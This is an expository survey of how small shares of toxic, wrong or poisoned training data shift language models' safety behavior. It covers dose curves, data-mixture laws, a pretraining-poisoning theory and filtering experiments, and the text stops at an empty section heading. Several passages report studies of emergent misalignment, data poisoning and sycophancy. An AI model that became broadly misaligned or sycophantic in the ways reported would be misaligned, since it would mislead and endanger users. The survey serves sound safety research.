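# Predicting how small shares of harmful training data change a language model's safety behavior

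## What is being predicted, and from what?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers train it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), many of them from the web, and adjust it after every batch to make its predictions slightly more accurate. Web text includes racial abuse, fraud manuals and medical nonsense. Developers filter out much of this before training, but filters miss some of it and remove some useful text by mistake. A stricter filter removes more useful text, so some undesirable text stays in. The practical questions are whether a model whose training data is 1% undesirable will behave measurably worse than one at 0.1%, and whether anyone can know this before paying for the training run.

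### The stages of training

Training runs in stages, and the first uses most of the data. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, pretraining covered 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Midtraining continued next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected data. Post-training then turned the model into an assistant. It began with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a verifier scores the outcome, and ended with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. A smaller open model in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) had up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining and a short stage on long documents. Its post-training followed a different order,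 starting with fine-tuning on examples, then preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning.

A base model is a model that has finished pretraining but has not been trained as an assistant. It continues text and does not yet answer questions in a consistent voice. The stages of training are not sharply separated. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and it is simplest to treat it as a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, selected dataset.

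Undesirable text gets into pretraining data through the web crawl. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label three million web pages. They classed 4.1% of the documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, as toxic. The shares were 2.1% for C4 and 3.9% for FineWeb, which are both filtered datasets. Midtraining data goes through more selection, but some of it comes from the same kinds of source.

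Post-training datasets are usually far smaller than pretraining datasets, and people or other models write much of the text specifically for training, so bad answers are a bigger problem than stray web pages. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways this problem can arise: poor data quality, deliberate poisoning by an attacker, and supervision too weak to tell wrong answers from right ones. Weak supervision matters most in reinforcement learning, where the dataset may contain only harmless questions. The model writes the bad answers during training and a faulty grader rewards them, so there is no fixed set of text whose harmful share could be measured in advance.

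### Four kinds of undesirable text

Toxic language insults, demeans or threatens. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for rudeness and disrespect, and uses posts from the forum 4chan as its source of toxic text.

Harmful instructions tell a reader how to do damage, such as committing financial fraud or buying drugs online, and are often civil in tone. Mendu and colleagues use "toxic" in a broader sense that also includes these instructions, pornography and disinformation. They distinguish toxic text from "topical" text, which discusses a harm neutrally, as an article on suicide prevention does. In C4, 6.8% of documents are topical and 2.1% are toxic. In FineWeb, the figures are 10.6% and 3.9%. A filter that reacts only to vocabulary will remove a lot of topical text along with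 the toxic text.

Wrong or deceptive answers are harder to spot because their wording may show no sign of a problem. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously incorrect one and a subtly incorrect one. The subtly incorrect answers read like competent advice, so a toxicity classifier is unlikely to flag them. Fine-tuning on them can still cause emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior on questions far from the training topic.

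Text that describes AI systems misbehaving differs from other kinds of harmful training data because most of it is harmless or even valuable to a human reader. It includes science fiction, news stories and safety research. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the worry that a model learns from such text how AIs behave and then acts accordingly. The paper's blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, but it caught general discussion of AI as well as stories of hostile machines, so the share that describes misbehavior must be smaller.

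Most such figures rest on automatic labels, which are rough. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a safety classifier over their whole pretraining corpus, scoring documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). They then had a stronger model recheck 975 documents scored 5. It confirmed 2.7% as severe and judged 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain-registration records, source code and safety data sheets. The audit covered only documents the classifier had flagged, so it doesn't measure how much harmful text the classifier missed.

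### Share and count

Share means the fraction of the training data that is undesirable. A share is of little use without a unit, such as documents or tokens, and a training stage. Minder and colleagues counted a document as harmful if it scored 3 or higher. By that rule, harmful text made up 4.7% of their deduplicated pretraining documents but 5.5% of the tokens in the training run. The two figures need not match, because documents differ in length and the corpus repeated some of them two to seven times. Count means the number of undesirable documents or examples, regardless of the dataset's size.

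A dataset can have a larger share of harmful data than another but far fewer harmful examples. Tice and colleagues pretrained a model on 500 billion tokens of web text and added synthetic documents about misbehaving AI, at a share of roughly 1% of tokens, or about 5 billion. Including a smaller set for midtraining, there were about 7.4 million synthetic documents (some 2,780 for each of 2,671 test questions). Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of right and wrong answers, with the total fixed at 6,000 examples. If 10% of those examples are wrong, the set contains 600 wrong answers. That is ten times the pretraining share, but the count is smaller by a factor of about 12,000.

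When the size of the dataset is fixed, the share and the count of harmful documents rise together, so researchers cannot separate their effects. Li and colleagues held the amount of clean text constant and added toxic text, which also raises both. Whether share or count determines the effect is an empirical question. It matters most at shares of 1% and below, where a tiny share of a very large corpus can still be millions of documents.

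### What the tests measure

Toxicity scores come from a classifier applied to the model's output. Li and colleagues scored responses to prompts from two standard collections, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts.

An attack success rate is the percentage of adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer. It depends heavily on how many answers are sampled per prompt. Minder and colleagues sample five answers to most prompts and count a success if any of them is harmful. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, the attack success rate would be 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) with five answers per prompt, compared with 10% with one.

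A misalignment rate is the percentage of answers on a given test that count as misaligned, and these tests differ substantially. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each and recorded how often the model chose the misaligned one. Random choice would give a rate of 50%. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used four options, only one of them misaligned, so random choice would give 25%. Wang and colleagues gave the model 44 open-ended prompts, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used GPT-4o to check the answers for malicious intent or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. An ordinary assistant scores close to zero on this test. A rate of 20% would therefore be decent on the two-option test but alarming on the open-ended prompts.

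The safety tests look at what the model itself writes or chooses, whereas pretraining reduces the loss, which measures how well the model predicts existing text. Loss is the average of −log *p* over the tokens of a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39. A model can predict forum abuse very well and, after post-training, hardly ever produce any. Because loss is an average, large changes on a few tokens also have little effect on it. If a change in the data alters the loss by 0.5 on one token in a hundred, the overall loss moves by only 0.005.

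For a given model and dataset, loss carries some information about safety behavior. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned several models on narrow bad data such as risky financial advice, and in most cases misalignment rose steadily as the loss on that data fell. This relationship does not seem to carry over to other settings. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) examined how improbable harmful answers were under the models, which is a form of loss. In those experiments, the pattern of misalignment after reinforcement learning reversed from one training environment to another, and this measure did not track the reversal.

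### Four shapes of dose curve

A dose curve plots any one of these outcomes against the share of bad data. This table uses invented misalignment rates to illustrate four distinct shapes the curve can take.

| Share of bad examples | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2% | 2.8% | 6% | 10% | 22% |
| Threshold | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 22% |
| Saturating | 2% | 12% | 20% | 21% | 22% |
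| U-shaped | 10% | 9% | 6% | 5% | 22% |

If the curve is linear, each percentage point of harmful data that a filter removes brings the same improvement, and a developer should keep filtering until removing another point is no longer worth the effort. If there is a threshold, the developer can get safely below it and stop. If the curve saturates, cutting the share from 25% to 5% achieves almost nothing, because the first 1% does half the damage, and an imperfect classifier tends to leave that last 1% in the data. If the curve is U-shaped (a nonmonotonic effect), some bad data improves the final model, and a perfect filter would make it worse. An experiment that tested only 0% and 25% could not distinguish the linear, threshold and saturating curves.

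Real data shows more than one of these shapes. In the mixtures of Wang and colleagues, misalignment appeared when the share of bad data reached 25% for wrong health answers and 75% for insecure code, which looks like a threshold. But an internal signal that they associate with a toxic character had already risen substantially at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero, so part of the threshold may come from the test. Li and colleagues pretrained small models on data with toxic shares from 0% to 25%. The base models' toxicity rose with the share, but it followed a U-shaped curve when the same models were steered, meaning that their internal activations were shifted along a chosen direction as they wrote.

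### Three tasks under one name

Researchers use the word "prediction" for at least three tasks. One is interpolation, which estimates the outcome at a share between those already tried, for the same model and kind of data. Runs at 10% and 15% support a reasonable guess about the outcome at a share of 12%. Interpolating between 0% and 5% to estimate the outcome at 1% may be inaccurate. On the saturating curve above, a straight line between those two points gives an outcome of 5.6% at a 1% share, while the true value is 12%.

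Extrapolation means applying a result from small models to a large one. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, that research on data mixtures depends on it. In that literature, a share is a sampling weight, the probability of drawing the next piece of training text from a given source. Researchers commonly judge a mixture by the trained model's loss on held-out text. Many methods search for the best weights using a small proxy model and assume that mixtures will rank the same way for the large one. *K2-Horizon* is a current example of extrapolation, though its developers chose their mix by predicted benchmark scores.

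Safety behavior may be harder to extrapolate from small models to large ones. Ettinger and colleagues warn that small models can perform at chance on some tasks, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from. Effects can also grow with scale. Minder and colleagues inserted short reflections on values into pretraining documents, either from the start of pretraining or only near its end. On a test of risky choices, a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens did about 4 percentage points better with the early start than with the late one. At 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the advantage was 19 points.

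The most ambitious task is forecasting, which means predicting a dataset's effect before anyone has trained the model on it. Chen, Lee and colleagues give a forecaster the dataset, a description of the model and a type of failure, and ask for the probability that fine-tuning will make that failure significantly more common. Other researchers try to predict the size of the change. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), harmless-looking instruction data raised one model's rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 44.85%. The forecast was 52.10%, which was in the right direction but implied a rise nearly three times as large as the actual one.

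Accuracy is a misleading score for yes-or-no forecasts when most of the answers are "no". Only about 22% of the test cases in *Alignment Forecasting* were positive, so a forecaster that always answers "no" is right about 78% of the time. AUROC is the probability that a forecaster scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Always answering "no" therefore gives 0.5, the same as chance. Suppose a forecaster rates five datasets, giving 0.8 and 0.4 to the two that later prove harmful and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the harmless ones. The harmful dataset has the higher score in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it would still be 0.83 if all five scores were divided by ten, even though the forecaster would then give the harmful dataset it ranks highest only an 8% chance of doing harm.

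## Can data-mixture laws forecast safety behavior?

A data-mixture law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from the shares of its data sources. Developers use these laws to decide how much web text, code or academic writing to include in pretraining. Toxic text could enter the formula as one more source, and the law would then give a prediction for any share, including untested ones. The laws predict loss well, but much of the evidence for them comes from shares of 10% or more, and nobody seems to have fitted one to a safety outcome.

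### The exponential law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed the best-known formula, which they first circulated in 2024:

Lᵢ(r) = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ rⱼ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on held-out text from source i, and rⱼ is the share of training tokens that come from source j. The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove, and kᵢ, which is generally positive, scales the rest. Each tᵢⱼ describes how training on source j affects the loss on source i, and a negative value means the loss falls. When Ye and colleagues fitted the law to five broad groups of text, most groups had little effect on each other, but dialogue lowered the loss on internet text, and code and mathematics raised the loss on prose.

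The shares must add up to 1, so adding the same amount to every t only rescales k, and only the differences between the t values matter. Raising toxic text from 0 to 1% means removing an equal amount of other data, so the formula can only predict the net effect of the swap.

The law applies to one model size and one amount of training. To fit it, researchers train several models that differ only in their data mixture, measure the losses and find the coefficients that fit them best. Ye and colleagues began with two sources, GitHub code and web pages, and varied GitHub's share from 25% to 75%. After they subtracted a constant from the loss, the logarithm of the remainder was linear in GitHub's share. They then added a third source, books, and trained models on 32 mixtures for 30 billion tokens each. They fitted the law on 24 of these mixtures and predicted the losses for the other eight. The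 average error was 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web pages. Guessing the midpoint of the observed losses would have given errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10. The shares varied in steps of one eighth, so the smallest share above zero was 12.5%.

Training dozens of mixtures at full size would take far more compute than training the final model. Ye and colleagues therefore trained four small models, from 70 million to 410 million parameters, on 20 mixtures. For each mixture, they used one power law in training steps to predict the loss after longer training, and another in model size to predict the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model. They fitted the mixing law to these predicted losses and used it to look for the best mixture. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on that mixture needed 73% of the training steps to match the same model trained on the dataset's default mixture.

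One of their experiments addressed a question close to the one a developer would ask about toxic text. They continued training a small pretrained model on a blend of its original data and Python code, to find how much Python they could add before the loss on the original data rose above its starting value. Four mixtures were enough to predict the critical share, and a further run confirmed it. But the damage in this experiment was a rise in loss, which is what the law was built to predict.

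### Newer laws

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BiMix*, used a power law instead of an exponential:

Lᵢ(rᵢ, s) = (Aᵢ / rᵢ^αᵢ) × (Bᵢ / s^βᵢ + Cᵢ)

The loss on a source depends only on that source's own share rᵢ and on the number of training steps s. The other five symbols are fitted coefficients. Leaving out the interactions between sources keeps their number small, and Ge and colleagues could handle a dataset with 22 sources. They report a mean relative error below 0.2% when extrapolating the loss to longer training, and an R² above 0.97 on unseen mixtures. (R² is the fraction of the variation in the losses that the formula accounts for.)

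Instead of fitting a law of this kind, *RegMix* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains many very small models on different mixtures, fits a regression to the results and picks the mixture with the best predicted score. It then uses that mixture to train a model 1,000 times larger for 25 times as long. In one test, the resulting 1-billion-parameter model did best among 64 trained on different mixtures. The method assumes that mixtures keep their ranking at larger scale, which *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model theory, calls "rank invariance". Ye and colleagues cite evidence that rankings change with model size and training length, so they extrapolate the loss of each mixture before choosing one.

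More recent laws include model size. Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, fitted one formula in model size, number of tokens and source shares to models below 1 billion parameters, then used it to choose mixtures for models with 8 billion. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) presents CAMEL, a law in which a mixture's effect depends nonlinearly on model size, and tests the resulting mixtures on models of up to 55 billion parameters, of which about 1.2 billion are active for any one token.

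Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, tried to explain why the laws work. They assume that sources share basic skills, such as grammar and simple logic, and differ in their rare, specialized ones. A model has room for a limited number of skills. When one source gets a larger share, the model gains more from learning that source's rare skills and has less room for those of other sources, so the loss on one source can depend on the shares of all the others. A law built on this idea fitted the measured losses better than earlier formulas, with fewer coefficients, and found good mixtures for models larger than those used to fit it.

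Data-mixture laws are still weakest at extrapolation. *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025) attaches probabilities to predictions from small runs because earlier work had found plain extrapolation to be brittle. Chen, Miao and colleagues surveyed the field in 2026 and listed limited transfer between models, datasets and objectives among its main problems. They added that simple rules, such as sampling every source equally, are still strong baselines.

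### How accurate are the laws at 1%?

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the best independent test of the exponential law. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of two, three or seven sources and fitted the law to each combination. On average, R² was 0.991 and the mean squared error was 8.9 × 10⁻⁴. These numbers measure how closely the law matches the runs it was fitted to, which is an easier test than predicting new runs.

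Suppose k is 0.5, and t is −3 for a rare source and 0 for the text it replaces. Raising the rare source from 0 to 1% lowers the loss by 0.5 × (1 − e^−0.03), or about 0.015. The typical error of the fit is the square root of 8.9 × 10⁻⁴, or about 0.03, twice the size of the effect. Because the curve is fitted to many runs, it can estimate a slope more precisely than this comparison suggests, but most of those runs used shares far from 1%. In the two-source experiments of Chen, Hu and colleagues, each source's share ran from 10% to 90%. The other mixtures were drawn at random from distributions that put any given source below 1% only about one time in fifty.

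A high R² is also weak evidence that a formula is accurate for small shares. With the same k and t, raising the source's share from 10% to 90% changes the loss by 0.34, more than 20 times the effect of the first 1%. A formula that predicts the large changes well will have a high R² even if it is badly wrong near zero.

The choice of formula then matters a lot. The table compares two invented curves for the loss on a source. The exponential is 1.979 + 0.346 exp(−2.66r), and the power law is 2r^−0.05, which has the form of BiMix at a fixed number of steps.

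| Share of training tokens | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.24 | 2.07 | 2.01 |
| Power law | 2.83 | 2.52 | 2.24 | 2.07 | 2.01 |

Between 10% and 90%, the curves differ by at most 0.015, so an experiment with a typical error of 0.03 could hardly tell them apart. At 1% they differ by 0.2, and at 0.1% by 0.5. They also lead to opposite conclusions about filtering. On the exponential curve, cutting the source from 1% to 0.1% makes almost no difference to how well the model predicts text from that source. On the power law, that cut has a slightly larger effect than cutting from 10% to 1%.

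Neither formula is clearly right at small shares. Ye and colleagues rejected the power law because it gives an infinite loss at a share of zero, whereas a real model can still predict text from a source it has never seen, though less well. But Ge and colleagues used 22 sources, averaging 4.5% each, and still found nearly straight lines on logarithmic axes, which is consistent with a power law. Loss probably follows the power law down to some small share and then levels off, but these experiments don't show where.

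Even a law that fits well can lead to a poor choice of mixture. Chen, Hu and colleagues used the exponential law to choose mixtures after at most ten extra training runs. These mixtures beat equal sampling in four of the six settings. With all seven sources, the chosen mixture did worse, raising perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 1.6 from a baseline of 26.4. They suspect that ten runs were too few. With seven sources, the law has eight free coefficients for each source whose loss it predicts, so ten runs provide little extra data to average out the noise.

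### Which dose curves can the formula produce?

Suppose a developer gradually moves from one data mixture to another, for example by replacing ordinary web text with forum abuse. If each share changes at a constant rate, so does the sum inside the exponential. The loss then has the form c + k exp(a + bu), where u is the distance covered and a and b are constants. This curve either always rises or always falls, so it can't produce a nonmonotonic effect like the U-shaped toxicity curve that Li and colleagues found in steered models.

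Ye and colleagues needed curves that could change direction, since otherwise the best mixture would always be an extreme one. They got them by predicting the loss on several kinds of held-out text and taking a weighted average. More code lowers the loss on code and raises it on prose, so the average can fall before it rises. The exponential curve for each kind of text is convex, meaning its slope never decreases from left to right, and a sum of convex curves with positive weights is convex too. The average can therefore have one minimum but not two separate ones. It also can't be S-shaped, staying flat at first, changing steeply and then leveling off.

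This would be a serious limitation if a researcher used the formula to predict a misalignment rate instead of loss. With a positive k, the formula could describe harm that stays low and then accelerates, but not harm that levels off. A negative k would allow the curve to level off but rule out acceleration, so the researcher would have to know the curve's shape before fitting it. The formula can also predict rates above 100%.

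Other laws are more flexible. As Dai and Zheng summarize it, the law of Shukor and colleagues has the form Eᵢ + 1/(Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ hⱼ^γᵢⱼ), where hⱼ is the share of source j and the other symbols are fitted. If γ is greater than 1 for a rare source, the loss barely moves at first as that source's share grows, then drops, then levels off. The formula can therefore express a soft threshold, but researchers would need training runs on both sides of the threshold to locate it.

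### Thresholds for rare sources

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found sharp thresholds in a controlled setting. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. After pretraining, they tested whether the model could correctly complete sentences about these people.

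A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing when the biographies made up 25% of the training data or less. Above 30%, its accuracy climbed steadily. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on a larger set of biographies, still had near-zero accuracy at a 30% share but reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps. The jumps also appeared in the validation loss, so the thresholds don't come just from scoring each answer as right or wrong.

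More training hardly helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues extended the smaller model's training to 512 billion tokens at a share of 20%, so that it saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero. They also used a power law fitted to shares of 30% and above to predict how many steps the model would need to reach 40% accuracy. At a share of 25%, only five percentage points below the fitted range, it needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as predicted.

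Their explanation is that a model with limited capacity has to use it where it reduces the loss most. Learning a fact about one invented person takes up capacity and improves the prediction of only a few tokens. When biographies are rare, the same capacity reduces the loss more if the model uses it for general patterns in web text. Once the share of biographies is high enough, learning them reduces the loss more, and the model starts to learn them in large numbers.

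This reasoning also predicts how the threshold ratio of biographies to web text changes with model size. Suppose the loss on web text falls as M^−a, where M is the model's capacity. The reduction in that loss from one more unit of capacity then shrinks as M^−(a+1), and the threshold falls at the same rate. If a were 0.3, a model with ten times the capacity would have a threshold about 20 times lower. Gu and colleagues confirmed a power law of this kind for the synthetic biographies and for real facts from Wikipedia.

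Methods that rely on small test models are thus a poor fit for rare sources. A small model could learn no details from fraud manuals at a share of 1%, while a larger one trained on the same mixture learns most of them. Someone who looked only at the small model would conclude that the manuals were harmless. Since a model may learn nothing from a source that is rare enough, a filter might keep it from learning specific dangerous facts without catching every document that contains them.

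Both implications concern individual facts, and the thresholds that Gu and colleagues measured directly on small models lie far above 1%. An insulting tone, by contrast, recurs across huge numbers of forum posts and probably takes little capacity to learn, so their argument gives no reason to expect a threshold for it. They also found that a model remembers more when the same share consists of fewer facts repeated more often, an effect that a law based only on a source's share can't capture.

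### The search for a safety law

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a law that predicts toxicity, refusal or misalignment from the share of bad training data. In their survey, Chen, Miao and colleagues suggest that a mixture dominated by narrow or biased sources may indirectly make later safety training harder, but they give no formula for this effect.

Measured dose curves, mostly from fine-tuning, suggest why a single formula would be difficult. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found that one model's behavior shifted steadily with the share of harmful advice when it answered directly, but when it reasoned first, its behavior barely changed until the share reached 90%. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the overall misalignment rate rose with the share of insecure code, while the rate on some individual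 questions went up and down. A formula would therefore have to specify the test, including whether the model reasons first and which questions it answers, as precisely as the training data.

One possible way to forecast safety behavior is to predict loss from the share of harmful data, then predict behavior from that loss. CAMEL already uses this two-step approach for capabilities, with one law that predicts validation loss and a second that converts it into a benchmark score. For safety, the second step is missing because loss tracks misalignment only in some settings.

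In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) come closest to a law for how the share of bad data affects a model. They pretrained models on data with a controlled share of corrupted tokens and compared each one with a clean model of the same size and training length. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, which measures general damage to language modeling, was roughly proportional to ε^a, where ε is the share of corrupted tokens and a is a fitted exponent.

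The exponent a determines how much further cleaning reduces the damage. If a is 2, cutting the harmful share from 10% to 1% reduces the damage by a factor of 100. If a is 1, the factor is 10, and if a is 0.5, it is only about 3. In these experiments, the exponent was not a whole number and changed with both model size and training time, so developers can't simply apply a value measured on one model to another.

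Halder and colleagues show why a fractional exponent is surprising. A model trained to the optimum on clean data is at a minimum of the clean loss. A small share ε of bad data moves its parameters by a distance proportional to ε. The clean loss is nearly flat around a smooth minimum, so it rises only with the square of that distance, and the exponent a should be 2. To get other values, they assume that rare patterns carry much of the useful information in the data, and that a model that can learn more of these patterns is also more exposed to corrupted examples.

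The valley argument has an implication for safety that the paper doesn't discuss. Training minimizes the loss, not toxicity or misalignment, so there is no reason to expect the clean model to be at a minimum of either. If these quantities vary smoothly, a safety score should change in proportion to ε, while the clean loss changes in proportion to ε². At a 1% share, ε is 0.01 and ε² is 0.0001. A small amount of bad data could therefore measurably change behavior while barely changing the clean loss, which data-mixture laws usually track.

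Halder and colleagues' theory gives two different answers for very small shares of corrupted data. In a simplified model that they can solve exactly, the result depends on how much clean data there is for each feature the model must learn. A single corrupted example can dominate what the model learns about a feature with little clean data, but is diluted when there is plenty. For one choice of the model's settings, damage grows as the square root of the corrupted share when clean data is scarce, and in proportion to the share when it is plentiful. Cutting the share from 1% to 0.01% would then reduce the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. Halder and colleagues warn that the law they observed may not extend to arbitrarily small shares, and they leave that range to future experiments.

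There is some evidence that the output of base models the size of GPT-2 changes in a regular way as the toxic share of their training data rises from 5% to 20%. It comes from *LLMSurgeon* (2026), which addresses the reverse problem of estimating what a model was trained on from the text it writes. The paper tested versions of GPT-2 trained on about 12 billion tokens, with 5%, 10% or 20% of the tokens replaced by toxic prompts and their continuations from the Real Toxicity Prompts collection. The estimated toxic share rose with the true share, and the errors were small. The experiment did not test shares below 5%, and GPT-2 received no post-training, which might have hidden the difference.

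### Correction effort and model size

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes the formula B(N) = aN^α for each type of risk, where N is the size of the model and B is the "alignment burden", the amount of data or compute that a given safety method needs to bring the model to a fixed target. If α is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than the model. The formula has no term for the share of harmful data in the training mixture.

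Canale measured α in two studies with preregistered analysis plans. The first reused public data on text classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks. The compute needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew as N^0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. The second study covered Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. There, α was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the estimate was 0.89 but too uncertain to classify.

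Small models may also give too favorable a picture here. If the total burden is a sum of several power laws, the one with the largest exponent contributes little at small scale but dominates at large scale, so a fit to small models underestimates the exponent for large ones. In the Qwen models, the local exponents for false answers and risky dispositions rose toward 1 at the larger sizes. Canale makes no claim about today's frontier models.

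This formula does not include the share of bad training data. The exponents could help a developer estimate how much safety training a larger model will need, but not whether filtering its pretraining data from 1% toxic text to 0.1% would reduce that amount. Measuring how much safety training models of the same size need after pretraining on different shares of toxic text would address that question. Canale's studies varied model size instead.

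## What does filtering harmful text out of pretraining data change?

The most direct way to measure the effect of harmful pretraining text is to compare a model trained on a full dataset with one trained on a filtered copy. Such comparisons are rare because every filter setting needs its own pretraining run. Existing comparisons suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning much about biological weapons with little loss of its other abilities. Filtering has done much less to make models refuse harmful requests.

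### Toxicity filters

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the data. To test toxicity filters, they scored every document in C4 from 0 to 1 with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions and compared its results with those of a model pretrained on the full dataset.

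| Threshold | Data removed | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2% | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 5% | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 14% | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 24% | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 39% | −2.7 |

Models trained on heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognizing toxicity. The experiments were too expensive to repeat, so the gain of 0.2 is weak evidence, though a steady decline over five thresholds is harder to attribute to chance.

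Part of the decline may come from less training data, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because other filters also removed data but improved the scores. A quality filter that removed 9% of C4 raised the average by 2.5. An inverse filter, which removed the 8% of data with the lowest toxicity scores, raised it by 1.7 and produced the best toxicity recognition on every test set.

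The strictest filter also removed far more than most people would call toxic. It took out 39% of the data, whereas Mendu and colleagues classed 2.1% of C4's documents as toxic. (The copy of C4 in the filtering experiments did include pages that the standard version drops for containing swear words.)

The toxicity of the models' output also depended on more than the share of toxic text in their training data. Filtering out low-quality text made the models write more toxic text. In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues removed whole sources from the Pile, a collection of 22 datasets. Removing the books, about 7% of the data and among its most toxic parts, lowered the toxic-output score by 6.2. Removing Wikipedia, about 2% of the data and much less toxic than average, raised it by 4.2. If 5% of the Pile were toxic, removing Wikipedia would raise that share to only 5.1%, which can hardly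 explain the result. Perhaps training on Wikipedia's neutral prose makes a model's output less toxic.

### Removing knowledge about weapons

Later experiments filtered out specific knowledge instead of toxic language. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They replaced it with documents from a larger pool, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples. They tested the models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to weapons but not dangerous in themselves.

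After filtering, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly, and the mathematics results were noisy. The post describes the model only as medium-sized and does not give the share of data removed, so readers cannot plot the effect against the amount of harmful data.

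O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) published much more detail in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in midtraining. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed terms, most of them technical terms from biology. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 35 million) and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. A weaker filter treated the pretraining data the same way, but used a classifier to recheck the flagged midtraining documents and removed only 4.96% of all midtraining documents.

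The table shows accuracy on two versions of WMDP's biology questions. In the first, the prompt lists all four options. In the second, the model scores each answer separately, which makes guessing by elimination harder. Random guessing would score 25% on both.

| Filter | Options shown | Options hidden | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
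| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The weak filter worked about as well as the strong one, although it removed roughly half as many midtraining documents. Its higher general score comes almost entirely from one benchmark, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so the score is not good evidence that filtering makes models more capable.

The loss of knowledge was also hard to reverse. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of papers related to biological threats, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and they did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer.

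The word list alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, but most of these were probably ordinary biology and medicine. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model trained with a much looser filter, which removed a flagged document only if the classifier gave it at least a 50% chance of containing the target knowledge. That filter removed only 0.94% of the documents. Comparing this model with the others would show what removing about 1% achieves.

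### Which measures in *Safety Pretraining* worked?

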